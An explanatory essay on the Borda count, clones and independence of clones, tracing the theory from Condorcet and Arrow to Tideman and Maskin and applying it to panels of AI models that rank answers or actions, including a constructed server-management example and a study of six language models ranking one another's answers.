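# Combining rankings from several AI systems: the Borda count and the problem of near-duplicate options

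## Voting rules for rankings, and what a clone is

The Borda count is a voting rule that turns several rankings of the same options into one choice. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst. An option earns one point each time a voter places another option below it, and the option with the most points wins. Slovenia fills two seats in its National Assembly with a version of the rule, and many clubs and competitions use it too. The rule has also become relevant to artificial intelligence, because several AI models can rank the same candidate answers or possible actions, and someone then has to combine their rankings into a single decision.

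The Borda count has a weakness that specialists have long understood. Adding a near-copy of an existing option can change the winner, even though no voter has changed their mind. How much this matters for AI varies widely between cases. Explaining why requires some terms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

### Options, voters and profiles

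A *voter* supplies a ranking of the *options*, which are answers, actions, or sometimes AI models themselves. (Books on voting usually call them alternatives or candidates.) A *profile* is the full list of the voters' rankings. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner or, in some cases, a collective ranking.

The theory does not require voters to be human. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that ethical principles could be voters, each ranking an AI system's outputs by its own standard. An AI model can be a voter more literally. In constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, some written principles and two candidate answers labelled A and B. The probabilities it gives to the two labels are already a vote on two options, and they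 become training data for another model, which learns to score answers. If five models each rank six answers, the result is a profile in the ordinary sense.

Deciding what the options should be is harder. Conitzer and colleagues point out that they could in principle be all the possible settings of a neural network, which nobody could rank, or all the possible responses to a prompt. Most training methods instead use a small set of responses that people wrote or a model generated. Whoever draws up this list also decides how many near-copies it contains, which matters for everything below.

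### The rules

Plurality is the rule most people know. Each voter's top option gets one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. The rest of each ranking is ignored.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With *m* options, a voter gives *m* − 1 points to the top one, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. There is a second way to reach the same total: take each rival in turn, count the voters who prefer the option to that rival, and add up the counts. In symbols, for an option *x*,

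Borda(*x*) = Σ over voters (number of options the voter places below *x*) = Σ over rivals *y* (number of voters who prefer *x* to *y*).

A Borda score is also a sum of head-to-head results, which is why people sometimes use the rule without intending to hold an election.

In each round of instant runoff, the option with the fewest first-place votes drops out, and each of its ballots goes to the next remaining option on that ballot. The rounds continue until one option has a majority.

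A *Condorcet winner* is an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. There may not be one, because it's possible for most voters to prefer A to B, most to prefer B to C, and most to prefer C to A. Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff can each fail to choose the Condorcet winner even when one exists.

Two further rules always elect the option that beats every other head-to-head, if there is one, and they differ only in how they handle circles. Tideman (1987) proposed one of them, Ranked Pairs, in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*. It sorts the head-to-head contests by the size of the majority and accepts their results one by one, largest first, skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting order wins.

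Schulze's rule, which Markus Schulze devised later, compares chains of majority victories. If A beats C and C beats B, for example, there is a chain from A to B through C. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The rule places A above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

These differences are not academic. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three options on which the rules come apart:

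| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count here gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. C has only six first places but thirteen second places, for 25 points. B has nine first places and six second places, for 24. A gets 20, so the Borda order is C, B, A.

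Under instant runoff, C drops out first because it has the fewest first places, six. Four of its ballots pass to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11. The final order is A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda order.

Ranked Pairs uses the three head-to-head contests. C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11. These results form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The rule accepts the two larger majorities, C over A and B over C, and must then discard A's victory over B, which gives the order B, C, A. Schulze's rule gives the same order because the weakest margin in the chain from B through C to A is three votes, while A's direct victory over B has a margin of one.

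With the same ballots, each of the three options wins under some respectable rule, so the choice of rule determines the winner on a profile like this one.

### From Condorcet's objection to Arrow's theorem

Nicholas of Cusa, a churchman and philosopher, proposed the Borda count in 1435. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, devised it again in 1770, and it is named after him. The Marquis de Condorcet was his main opponent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the two men as the founding fathers of voting theory.

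One complaint against the Borda count was that voters could cheat by putting a dangerous rival at the bottom of their ballots. Borda replied that his scheme was only for honest men. Condorcet raised a more fundamental objection, which applies even when voters are honest. He held that the Borda count relies on irrelevant factors, because the result between two options can depend on where voters place some other option.

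The 23 voters show what he meant. With all three options on the list, C beats B under the Borda count by 25 points to 24. If A is removed from every ballot, B wins, because 13 voters prefer B to C and 10 prefer C to B. Nobody has changed their mind about B and C. The reversal comes entirely from the four voters who ranked the options C, A, B. Removing A cuts the lead that each of them gives C over B from two points to one.

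In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a large part of this trouble is unavoidable. He looked for a rule that combines individual rankings into one collective ranking that covers every option and contains no circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out the four conditions he placed on the rule. It must work for any coherent set of individual preferences. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. No single voter may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become those of the group. And the collective comparison of two options must depend only on how the voters compare those two, which Arrow called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions.

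At least one of Arrow's conditions therefore has to be dropped or weakened. Hardly anyone wants a dictator, or a rule that overrides a unanimous vote. Another option is to assume that preferences follow a certain pattern, for instance that the options lie along a line and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. That may hold for tax rates, but it is a lot to assume about the answers to an open question. This leaves the independence condition. Conitzer and colleagues describe the need to weaken it as the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow, because the alternatives are dictators, oligarchies or voters with a veto.

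There is also a more direct reason to think that the condition asks too much, at least in the version that concerns removing options from the list. Go back to the 23 voters and suppose that a rule picks C. Remove A, and a majority prefers B to C. Suppose that it picks B instead. Remove C, and a majority prefers A to B. If it picks A, remove B, and a majority prefers C to A. Any rule that follows the majority when only two options are left will therefore be inconsistent somewhere on this profile, whatever it does with all three. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, draw the general conclusion. Consistency of choice across different lists of options would be attractive, but because majorities can run in circles no practical rule can have it. (Strictly speaking this is a different condition from Arrow's, which keeps the list fixed and varies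 the rankings. The two often go under the same name.)

How far to weaken the condition is a matter of judgement. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning, contains a version that the Borda count satisfies. It lets the result between two options depend only on which of them each voter prefers and how many other options the voter places between them. This seems reasonable, since the four voters who ranked C, A, B put A between C and B, which may be a sign that they felt strongly about the difference.

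Treating an option ranked between two others as evidence of a stronger preference stops being reasonable when that option is a copy of one of them. Suppose a voter ranks one answer first, a paraphrase of it second and a rival answer third. The paraphrase is no evidence of how strongly the voter prefers the first answer to the rival.

### Clones

Tideman found the problem when he was twelve. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way contest.

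His 1987 paper defines a set of *clones* as a group of two or more options, but not all the options on the list, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two members of the group or level with a member. Voters don't have to agree on the order inside the group. Half of them can rank Michelle above Charlotte and half the reverse, as long as nobody ranks Tideman between the two or level with either.

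A voting rule has *independence of clones* if it meets two conditions whenever there are clones on the list:

1. If one of the clones wins, taking any single clone off the list must still leave a clone as the winner. If none of them wins, taking one off must not hand victory to another.
2. An option outside the set wins if and only if it still wins after one of the clones leaves the list.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a group deciding where to have dinner. In the group, 52 per cent prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. Then someone points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and insists on treating them as separate options. Nobody cares much about the floor, but everyone has to rank the two, and the Chinese restaurant's supporters divide evenly. Of the whole group, 26 per cent put the first floor on top and the second floor next, and 26 per cent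 do the reverse. The other 48 per cent put the Indian restaurant first, so it now wins under plurality, against 26 per cent for each floor.

The two floors are clones, since no voter ranks the Indian restaurant between them. With one floor off the list, the Chinese restaurant wins again, by 52 to 48. Plurality breaks both of Tideman's conditions here because the clone splits its own side's votes, as Charlotte did.

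The conditions rightly allow an added clone to change *which* clone wins. If most of the people who want Indian food would rather sit on the first floor than the second, a rule with independence of clones can pick the first floor. But adding the second floor as an option must not make the Indian restaurant win if it would otherwise have lost.

Tideman's independence of clones is a much weaker condition than Arrow's, which covers every third option, however different it is from the other two. Tideman's covers only options that no voter separates from an option already on the list. It does not apply to the 23-voter example, where removing A changed the Borda winner, because each pair of options in that profile is separated by at least one voter, so none of them are clones. Workable rules can satisfy independence of clones, though not full consistency across lists. Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs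 and Schulze's rule all satisfy it if ties are handled carefully. The Borda count violates it in the opposite direction from plurality, since a copy ranked just below an option helps that option.

Zavist and Tideman explain why such options are called clones, even though the definition concerns only positions on ballots. Suppose every option has a location in a space of attributes, and voters rank options by how well those locations suit them. No voter has a reason to rank a third option between two that share a location, but some possible voter would if the two locations differed. A profile in which nobody separates two options is therefore consistent with the two being arbitrarily close together. On this view, a good rule should depend on which locations are available and ignore how many options are at each.

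The picture also shows that the definition does not always match similarity in content. Two quite different options can count as clones by accident, if the panel happens to lack the voters who would have separated them. This is a real possibility with a panel of three or five AI models, because there are so few rankings in which another option could come between them. Two answers may also have the same meaning, yet one voter may rank a third answer between them, through carelessness or because it preferred the wording of one. They are then not clones in Tideman's sense, and a rule with independence of clones guarantees nothing about them. Options that are almost clones, because most voters rank them together or because their content is almost the same, are *near-clones*. Conitzer and colleagues also mention a looser definition of a clone, by Laffond and others from 1996, which requires only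 that the two options have the same results in majority contests against every other option.

### Duplicate options and duplicate voters

Duplicate options are easy to confuse with duplicate voters, particularly when the same AI model can supply both. Suppose a developer asks one model for five answers to a question, and three of them are paraphrases of each other. Those three are duplicate options. If the developer then asks the same model to rank the answers five times, the panel also contains duplicate voters.

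Independence of clones applies only to options. Tideman's conditions don't prevent copies of a voter from changing the result, which can happen under any rule that counts voters equally. If two more voters with the ranking B, C, A join the original 23, B gains four points and C gains two, so B overtakes C in the Borda count by 28 to 27. A plain majority vote between two options has the same problem, although a list of two cannot contain clones by Tideman's definition. If the dinner party has 100 members and votes 52 to 48 against Indian food, adding five copies of someone who wants it changes the result to 53 to 52 in favor.

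That is a fault if the extra voters are one person's extra accounts, but not if they are different people with the same taste, who should each count. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this as *false-name-proofness*, the requirement that nobody can gain by taking part several times under different identities. They note that it matters for a vote over the internet but not for a show of hands in a meeting. Five calls to the same AI model look more like one person's five accounts than five people, although each call does add a little information if the model's rankings vary between calls.

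Duplicate options and duplicate voters also have different remedies. A developer can deal with duplicate options by changing the voting rule or by merging the copies before the vote. With duplicate voters, the developer must decide how much weight to give each one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that some voters might get less weight than others, for instance because one has influenced another and their judgements are not independent. That means giving up anonymity, the principle that a ballot counts the same whoever casts it. This principle is less appealing when the voters are copies of a program than when they are citizens. Under all the rules described above, copying every voter the same number of times leaves the winners unchanged. Tideman calls rules with this property *homogeneous*.

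### When a duplicate matters

Tideman put Charlotte on the ballot on purpose, but AI systems can produce duplicates without anyone intending it. Conitzer and colleagues concede that clones are a rare problem for people choosing restaurants, but argue that they may be quite common among a chatbot's responses. A language model that generates ten answers to a question might well produce seven that differ only in wording. If the voting rule treats these as seven separate options, the number of paraphrases can affect the result.

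Often this will do no harm. The vote may not be close, or the new winner may be a paraphrase of the old one, in which case the user gets the same advice. But if the paraphrases lift one course of action over a different one, the system acts differently than it would have without them. The practical question in each case is therefore whether a duplicate changes what an AI system does.

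## Five AI models choosing an action by Borda count

An AI system that manages a company's servers finds that a disk is almost full. It can ask the owner before deleting anything (option A) or delete the old log files straight away (option B). Five AI models rank the two actions. Three prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2, as it would win a majority vote.

This constructed example adds a third action, B2, which deletes the same files as B but with a slower command, so all five models rank it directly below B.

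| Number of models | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B2 |
| 2 | B | B2 | A |

A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B2 gets 2. The system deletes the files without asking, although three of the five models still rank asking first.

Freeman, Brill and Conitzer describe a similar situation in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. A robot has to cross a shallow stream. It can put on rain boots and wade, or walk some distance to a bridge. Several algorithms rank the plans by criteria such as time taken or the risk of getting wet. Wading becomes two plans if the list has separate entries for putting on the left boot first and the right boot first.

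### Where the extra points come from

Write N(*x*, *y*) for the number of voters who rank *x* above *y*. The Borda score of *x* is the sum of N(*x*, *y*) over all its rivals, so a copy of B adds one term to every option's sum. B gains N(B, copy), the number of voters who rank B above the copy. Any other option *x* gains the number of voters who rank it above the copy. Since nobody ranks *x* between B and its copy, that number is the same as N(*x*, B). Each copy therefore changes B's position relative to *x* by

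N(B, copy) − N(*x*, B).

In the disk example this is 5 − 3 = 2, which turns B's deficit of one point into a lead of one.

Two different things are going on inside that expression, and it helps to separate them. With *n* voters, it equals

[N(B, copy) − *n*/2] + [*n*/2 − N(*x*, B)].

The left-hand bracket is the points B gets against its copy, minus the points it would get if half the voters preferred each. The right-hand bracket reflects the extra weight on the contest between *x* and B, since *x* now faces both B and the copy. This helps whichever of *x* and B the majority prefers.

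For the five models, the brackets come to 2.5 and −0.5. The extra weight on the contest between A and B favours A, which wins it. B wins overall only because it gets five points for beating a slower version of itself.

A voter who ranks one option above another gives it a lead of one point, plus one more for every option in between. On the two ballots that favour B, adding B2 widens B's lead over A from one point to two. On the other three ballots, B2 ranks below both, and A's lead over B stays at one point. The two models that favour B now give it a combined lead of four points, while the other three give A a combined lead of three, so B finishes one point ahead.

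### How many copies it takes

A larger majority gives A some protection. In the table below, every model ranks all the copies directly below B.

| Models preferring A to B | A's lead before copying | B's gain per copy | Copies B needs to win outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | No number is enough |

The pattern holds for any number of voters and options. Suppose that *x* leads B by D points. After *k* copies are added, all ranked directly below B, the lead is D − *k*(*n* − N(*x*, B)). If at least one voter prefers B to *x*, each copy reduces the lead by at least one point, and enough copies eliminate it. If every voter prefers *x* to B, each copy gives both options *n* points and the lead stays the same. With enough copies, B therefore wins unless every voter ranks the same rival above it, even if each voter prefers some option to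 B.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko proved this in *Cloning in Elections* (2010). They imagine a campaign manager who can replace candidates with groups of clones. Under the Borda count, the manager can turn a loser into a winner whenever the loser is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that for each rival, at least one voter prefers the loser to that rival.

Suppose five models rank six actions. Four of them put action A first and action Z last, while the fifth puts Z first and A last. A has 20 points and Z has 5. Each copy of Z that all five models rank directly below it brings Z one point closer to A and to each of the other actions, none of which can start with more than 20. Sixteen copies are enough to make Z the outright winner, although four of the five models consider it the worst of the original six actions. Writing sixteen versions of a plan would be a lot of work for a campaign manager,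 but a language model can do it easily. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about votes on drafts of a text, where anyone can add a near-duplicate of an existing draft.

The theorem depends on how voters order the copies, which the manager cannot normally control. Elkind and colleagues count a cloning strategy as possible if it works for *some* ordering, and cloning helps most when every voter orders the copies the same way. Suppose instead that the five models see no difference between B and B2, and each orders them by a coin toss. Deleting the files then wins outright only if all five tosses agree, which happens one time in sixteen. With a four-to-one split, which happens five times in sixteen, the more popular copy ties with A at 6 points. A still wins the other ten times. Further copies hurt B on average,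 because each adds about 2.5 points to B's score and 3 to A's.

Many interchangeable paraphrases are therefore less dangerous to a majority choice than the disk example suggests. But one paraphrase is usually a little clearer or more complete than the others, and models with similar training may well agree on which one.

Elkind and colleagues also describe a case in which the order of the new copies makes no difference. If the list already contains an "inferior clone", an option that every voter ranks right below the one the manager wants, the manager can copy that option instead of the favourite. B2 is such an option. However the five models order further copies of B2, they will all rank B above the whole group, and B gains two points on A with each copy. A generator that produces one polished answer and several clumsy versions of it can have the same effect without anyone planning it.

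Elkind and colleagues show that a computer can find the cheapest way to rig a Borda count with clones in time proportional to the size of the problem, if every copy costs the same and the manager can dictate the order of the clones. If some options cost more to copy than others, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection to a panel of five models choosing among a handful of actions, because trying out possible lists is not much work.

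### Copies of an option that loses

In every case so far, the copy or its original has benefited. Copies can also determine which of two uncopied options wins. Ten voters rank three options as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | a | c |
| 1 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

The scores are 12 for *a*, 11 for *b* and 7 for *c*. Option *a* also beats each of the others 6 to 4 head-to-head, so it is the Condorcet winner.

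We now add two copies of *c* and assume that the voters divide evenly over the order of the three versions (for example, five use one order and five the reverse). Six voters rank *a* above *c*, so *a* gains 6 points from each copy and finishes with 24. Seven voters rank *b* above *c*, so *b* gains 7 points from each copy and finishes with 25. Each version of *c* has 17. Option *b* wins because *c* appears on the list three times, even though *c* was never close to winning. With only one copy, *a* and *b* would have tied at 18.

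The voters split evenly over the versions of *c*, so no version gets an advantage from beating the others. The whole change comes from the extra weight on contests against *c*, where *b* does slightly better than *a*.

Adding two copies of *c* reverses the order of *a* and *b* because of one voter. Nine voters rank *c* either below both *a* and *b* or above both, so copies of *c* don't change the gap between *a* and *b* on those ballots. The remaining voter ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* third, which originally gives *b* a lead of two points over *a*. With three versions of *c* in between, that lead grows to four points, more than the net advantage of three points that *a* has among the other voters.

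This kind of reversal is harder to notice than the one with the log files. A developer running a panel of AI models will probably suspect a problem if B2 appears next to B near the top of the results. Here, neither *a* nor *b* has a copy, and three versions of a rejected action near the bottom look harmless.

### Ties, other point scales and merging

An obvious fix for the disk example is to let the models rank B and B2 as tied. Under the usual convention, tied options split the points for the positions they occupy equally, so each model gives B and B2 half a point each for their tie with each other. A then wins with 6 points to 4.5 each for B and B2, and the system asks the owner.

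This repair is completely reliable when the list contains only two distinct actions and the models mark all copies as ties. Suppose there are *j* extra copies of A and *k* extra copies of B. The difference between A's score and B's score is

(2 + *j* + *k*) × (N(A, B) − *n*/2).

The number of copies changes the size of the difference but never its sign, so the majority always gets its way.

The result depends on how tied options share points. If each gets the points for the highest position in the tie, B and B2 both get 7 against A's 6, and the original problem returns. If each gets the points for the lowest position, copying an option can make it lose. Suppose three models prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. Without a copy, B wins 3 to 2. If every model ranks B2 level with B, B still gets 3 points but A gets 4.

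With three distinct options, even the half-point convention fails. If the ten voters mark all three versions of *c* as tied, the scores are still 24 for *a* and 25 for *b*, because ties among the copies don't change how many points *a* and *b* get for ranking above them.

Another idea is to change the points. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, describes the system that Nauru, a small Pacific state, has used for parliamentary elections since 1971. A first preference is worth one point, a second half a point, a third a third of a point, and so on. Applied to the five models without copies, this gives A 4 points and B 3.5. Adding copies below B leaves its score unchanged, because B stays first on two ballots and second on three, but A loses points as it moves further down the two ballots that put it last. The Nauru scale therefore only delays the failure, since A is still ahead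 after one copy, level with B after two and behind after three.

Changing the points scale wouldn't prevent this either. Freeman and colleagues prove that a rule with fixed points for each position is independent of clones only if it gives every position the same number of points and so ignores the ballots. Repeating the Borda count in rounds and dropping the lowest scorer each time doesn't solve the problem. In a four-voter example from the same paper, this procedure always puts *a* first, but when two clones replace *a*, *c* can finish first under some ways of breaking ties.

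Merging the copies before the vote fixes both constructed examples. Slinko (2013), in *Can We Win the Clone War?*, suggests something similar for choices among plans of action, where the set of possible plans may be huge and it may be reasonable to establish first which plans differ fundamentally and which are minor variations. Deciding what to merge is difficult. A program that uses only the rankings could merge any options that every voter ranks next to each other. In the ten-voter profile, only the voter who ranked *b*, *c*, *a* puts another option between *a* and *b*. Without that voter, the program would merge the two main contenders. A program that compares the options' content would avoid this mistake but would need a threshold for similarity. Developers can also give similar options less weight, or use a rule such as Ranked Pairs that exact clones cannot distort.

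### Extra candidates in Kiribati

Kiribati, a Pacific island republic, is a real case of extra nominations under a Borda-type rule. Three or four members of parliament could stand for president. When there were more than four hopefuls, each member of parliament ranked four of them. The choices were worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the most points went on to a national election.

The 1991 election was important because the country's first president had served the maximum three terms. Four groups in parliament each nominated two candidates. Reilly gives the full count, relying on a detailed study by Howard Van Trease.

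| Nominee | Group | First preferences | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 22 |

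The government and the Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, had agreed to swap preferences. They gave their lower preferences to weak candidates instead of Tito and Tentoa, two of the most popular politicians in the country, which kept both off the national ballot. Boanareke and Tinga took two of the four places with no first preferences. Together they had 25 of the 41 second preferences and 26 of the 41 third preferences. Both went home to their islands, did not campaign, and together won less than 10 per cent of the national vote. Teannaki became president. Kiribati stopped using the method in 2002.

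The result depended on the extra candidates. If each group had nominated only its leader, there would have been four candidates for four places, and Tito and Tentoa would have advanced automatically.

Still, Kiribati is not a clean example of the clone failure, because Boanareke and Tinga were not clones of their leaders in Tideman's sense and the alliance also relied on its members to vote tactically. In the constructed cases, every voter is honest and the failure comes only from the list of options. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight voting rules in computer simulations and found the Borda count among the most vulnerable to strategic voting and instant runoff the least. A developer who trusts five models to rank honestly need not worry about tactical voting, but a slanted list can still distort the result.

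### The case for the Borda count

Defenders of the Borda count value features that are relevant to a panel of models. Reilly says it tends to select the most broadly acceptable option, which may not be the one with the most enthusiastic supporters. He cites simulations that Samuel Merrill published in 1984, with seven voting systems and an electorate of 25. The Borda count was the most likely of the seven to pick a Condorcet winner and the best at picking the option with the highest total benefit to the voters. It did better on total benefit as the number of candidates grew.

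The Borda result in the disk example is easier to defend if the third action is a real alternative. Suppose B2 is replaced with C, which moves the old files to cheaper storage, and the ballots otherwise stay the same. Three models rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B still wins by 7 points to 6, but every model now ranks it first or second, and two models rank asking the owner below two quite different actions, perhaps because the server will crash before the owner replies. A majority vote between A and B would not reflect how low those two models rank A.

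Maskin (2024) turns this intuition into a theorem in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Maskin thinks Arrow's independence condition has a good purpose, to prevent similar candidates from splitting their supporters' votes. In his example of a Republican primary, Rubio draws first-place votes away from Kasich and lets Trump win under plurality, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump.

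But Arrow's condition also means that the result can't depend on how strongly people feel. Maskin therefore weakens it in the same way as the Stanford textbook, so that the collective ranking of *x* and *y* can also depend on how many options each voter places between them.

To justify this, Maskin imagines a spectator who doesn't know how much a voter values each option and can't tell the options apart in advance. For this spectator, every way of assigning three levels of value (high, middle and low) to *x*, *y* and *z* is equally likely, an assumption Maskin calls *exchangeability*. If *z* lies between *x* and *y*, those two have the high and low levels. If *z* lies above or below both, they have neighbouring levels, which are closer together. So the gap between *x* and *y* is wider on average when *z* is in the middle.

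He then shows that only the Borda count satisfies the weakened condition along with a set of milder ones. The rule must work for every combination of ballots, treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and respond when an option moves up on somebody's ballot. If several separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top must also come top when they vote together. Small changes in the make-up of the electorate must not flip the result from one strict preference to the opposite without passing through a tie.

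The proof assumes a continuous mass of voters, and Maskin lists the finite case as an open question. It also concerns rules that rank every option, while a panel choosing an action needs only a winner. So the theorem doesn't establish that the Borda count is the only acceptable rule for five models. The argument about strength of preference is still worth taking seriously for a panel of any size.

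### Whether the defence covers clones

Maskin says that his condition rules out spoilers and vote-splitting, but his definition of a spoiler is too narrow for this to answer the clone objection. He counts candidate X as a spoiler for Y if Y beats Z when every voter ranks X last, but loses to Z when some voters move X to the top. An earlier article, *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (Maskin, 2020), likewise describes vote-splitting as popular candidates dividing the vote and letting in an unpopular one. In both accounts similar options hurt each other, whereas the problem with the Borda count is that B2 helps B.

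Maskin's own example of the Borda count working as it should has the same structure as the disk example. In it, 45 per cent of voters rank *x*, *z*, *y* and 55 per cent rank *y*, *x*, *z*. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, *x* gets 245 points per hundred voters and *y* gets 210. If the first group moves *z* to the bottom, *y* wins by 255 to 245. Maskin takes the first group's original placing of *z* between *x* and *y* as a sign that they may strongly prefer *x* to *y*. But every voter in the original profile ranks *z* directly below *x*, so the two are clones in Tideman's sense, and *x* beats the majority's favourite because its clone is also on the ballot.

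The weakened condition allows this. It compares profiles with the same list of options, so the closest equivalent to leaving B2 out is putting it last on every ballot. A then beats B by 8 points to 7. Moving B2 to directly below B doesn't change the three ballots that favour A. On the other two, it raises the number of options between B and A from zero to one, and the condition lets the collective ranking change when that number changes.

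Whether the result *should* change depends on exchangeability, and a known copy breaks that assumption. If we know that B2 is B with a slower command, we also know that each model values the two almost equally. B2 will then land between B and A on exactly those ballots that rank B above A, however strong or weak the preference, so its position adds no information about how much the model prefers B to A. The Borda count still gives B an extra point on each of those ballots.

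Many copies make the distortion extreme. In the example with Z and its sixteen copies, the one model that prefers Z to A gives Z a 21-point lead, while each of the other four models gives A a 5-point lead. Nobody looking at the actions themselves would conclude that one model cares more than four times as much as any of the others. Maskin's argument about the spectator shows only that when a model ranks an option between two others, the gap between those two is wider on average. It doesn't establish how wide the gap is, and it doesn't justify adding a full point for every paraphrase.

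In reply to the objection that options are not interchangeable, Maskin argues that a society often chooses its voting rule long before it knows what the options will be. At that point nobody can say which options will be similar, so exchangeability fairly describes what people know. This is a reasonable defence of adopting the Borda count for unknown future votes if nobody tampers with the lists. It is weaker for a panel of AI models, because the developer can read the options before counting the votes, and another program can easily compare them. If someone adds copies on purpose, the options were never interchangeable, since that person copies whichever option they want to help.

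Maskin conjectures that his theorem also holds when voters can rank options as tied, with tied options sharing their points equally, and he reports that a 2023 paper by Kim proves this for three options. In the disk example, sharing points gives the right answer if the ballots rank B and B2 as tied. It still gives the wrong answer for the ten voters, where *b* beats *a* because one voter put three versions of the same losing option between them.

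Maskin's defence therefore holds when the middle option is cheaper storage, a separate action whose position may reveal something about the two models that object to asking, but not when it is the slower command. Since the ballots are identical in the two versions, no rule that uses only the ballots can treat them differently. A developer who wants the benefit of the Borda count without its problem with near-duplicates has to look at what the options are.

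## Language models ranking answers and each other

The server example uses invented models and ballots, but researchers have had real language models rank answers and have counted their ballots using the Borda count and several other voting rules.

### Six models rank one another's answers

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, gave six language models the same questions. Each model answered every question and then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told which model had written each one. Three of the six were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. The others were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus.

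For each question, Gao and colleagues combined the six rankings under several rules, including the Borda count, instant runoff and *average rank*, which orders the answers by their mean position on the ballots. *Copeland's rule* counts how many rivals an answer beats in head-to-head majority votes and subtracts the number that beat it. The *Kemeny-Young rule* picks, from all possible orders of the answers, the one that contradicts the voters least. Each time a voter ranks a pair of answers the other way round counts as one contradiction.

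The reference ranking came from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The table gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the six models and the Arena's. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and negative values mean the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions. GPT-4 wrote the general questions for the experiment, and the arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a primary-school-level test.

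| Method | General questions, mean | General questions, median | Arithmetic, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny-Young | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Copeland | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Borda count | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Average rank | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Instant runoff | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Best single model on each measure | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Kemeny-Young came closest to the human ranking on the general questions. On those questions, the Borda count had a mean no better than the best single judge's, although its median was higher. On arithmetic, a single version of GPT-4o had the same median as the best panels.

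The differences between the leading rules may be mostly noise. Average rank is equivalent to the Borda count when every ballot is complete, since each extra Borda point improves an answer's mean position by the same amount. The small gap between them presumably comes from how the comparison treated scores and ties. Gao and colleagues also tested "Kendall aggregation", which they say is equivalent to Kemeny-Young on complete rankings. It averaged 0.345 on the general questions, against 0.367 for Kemeny-Young and 0.342 for Copeland. If two versions of the same rule can differ by that much, Kemeny-Young's lead over Copeland is weak evidence that it is the better rule.

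The poor result for instant runoff is also hard to interpret. With six ballots and six answers, several answers will often have no first-place votes, so the tie-breaking rule decides which of them is eliminated early. Tie-breaking could explain a weak correlation but is unlikely to explain a negative one. At least one other figure for this rule must be wrong, because the mean correlation of 0.569 on the arithmetic problems is too high to be consistent with the quartiles in the same table.

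The human ranking is also an imperfect standard, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by their general record and nobody rated the answers in this experiment. If the most popular model answers one question badly, a panel that ranks that answer last will agree less with the human ranking. Averaging over a whole test reduces this problem, and Kemeny-Young's correlation with the human ranking is then 0.94 on arithmetic, 0.91 on creative writing and 0.71 on a Chinese-language exam. Gao and colleagues write that their method beats a ranking by accuracy on every benchmark, but their figures for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, are 0.93 for accuracy and 0.92 for Kemeny-Young.

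The experiment doesn't test how adding a copy of an answer affects the result, although the ballots probably already included near-copies. Three versions of GPT-4o may well write similar answers, and on easy arithmetic most of the six answers probably reach the same number. Gao and colleagues could test the effect without collecting new ballots by deleting two of the three GPT-4o answers from every ranking and recounting.

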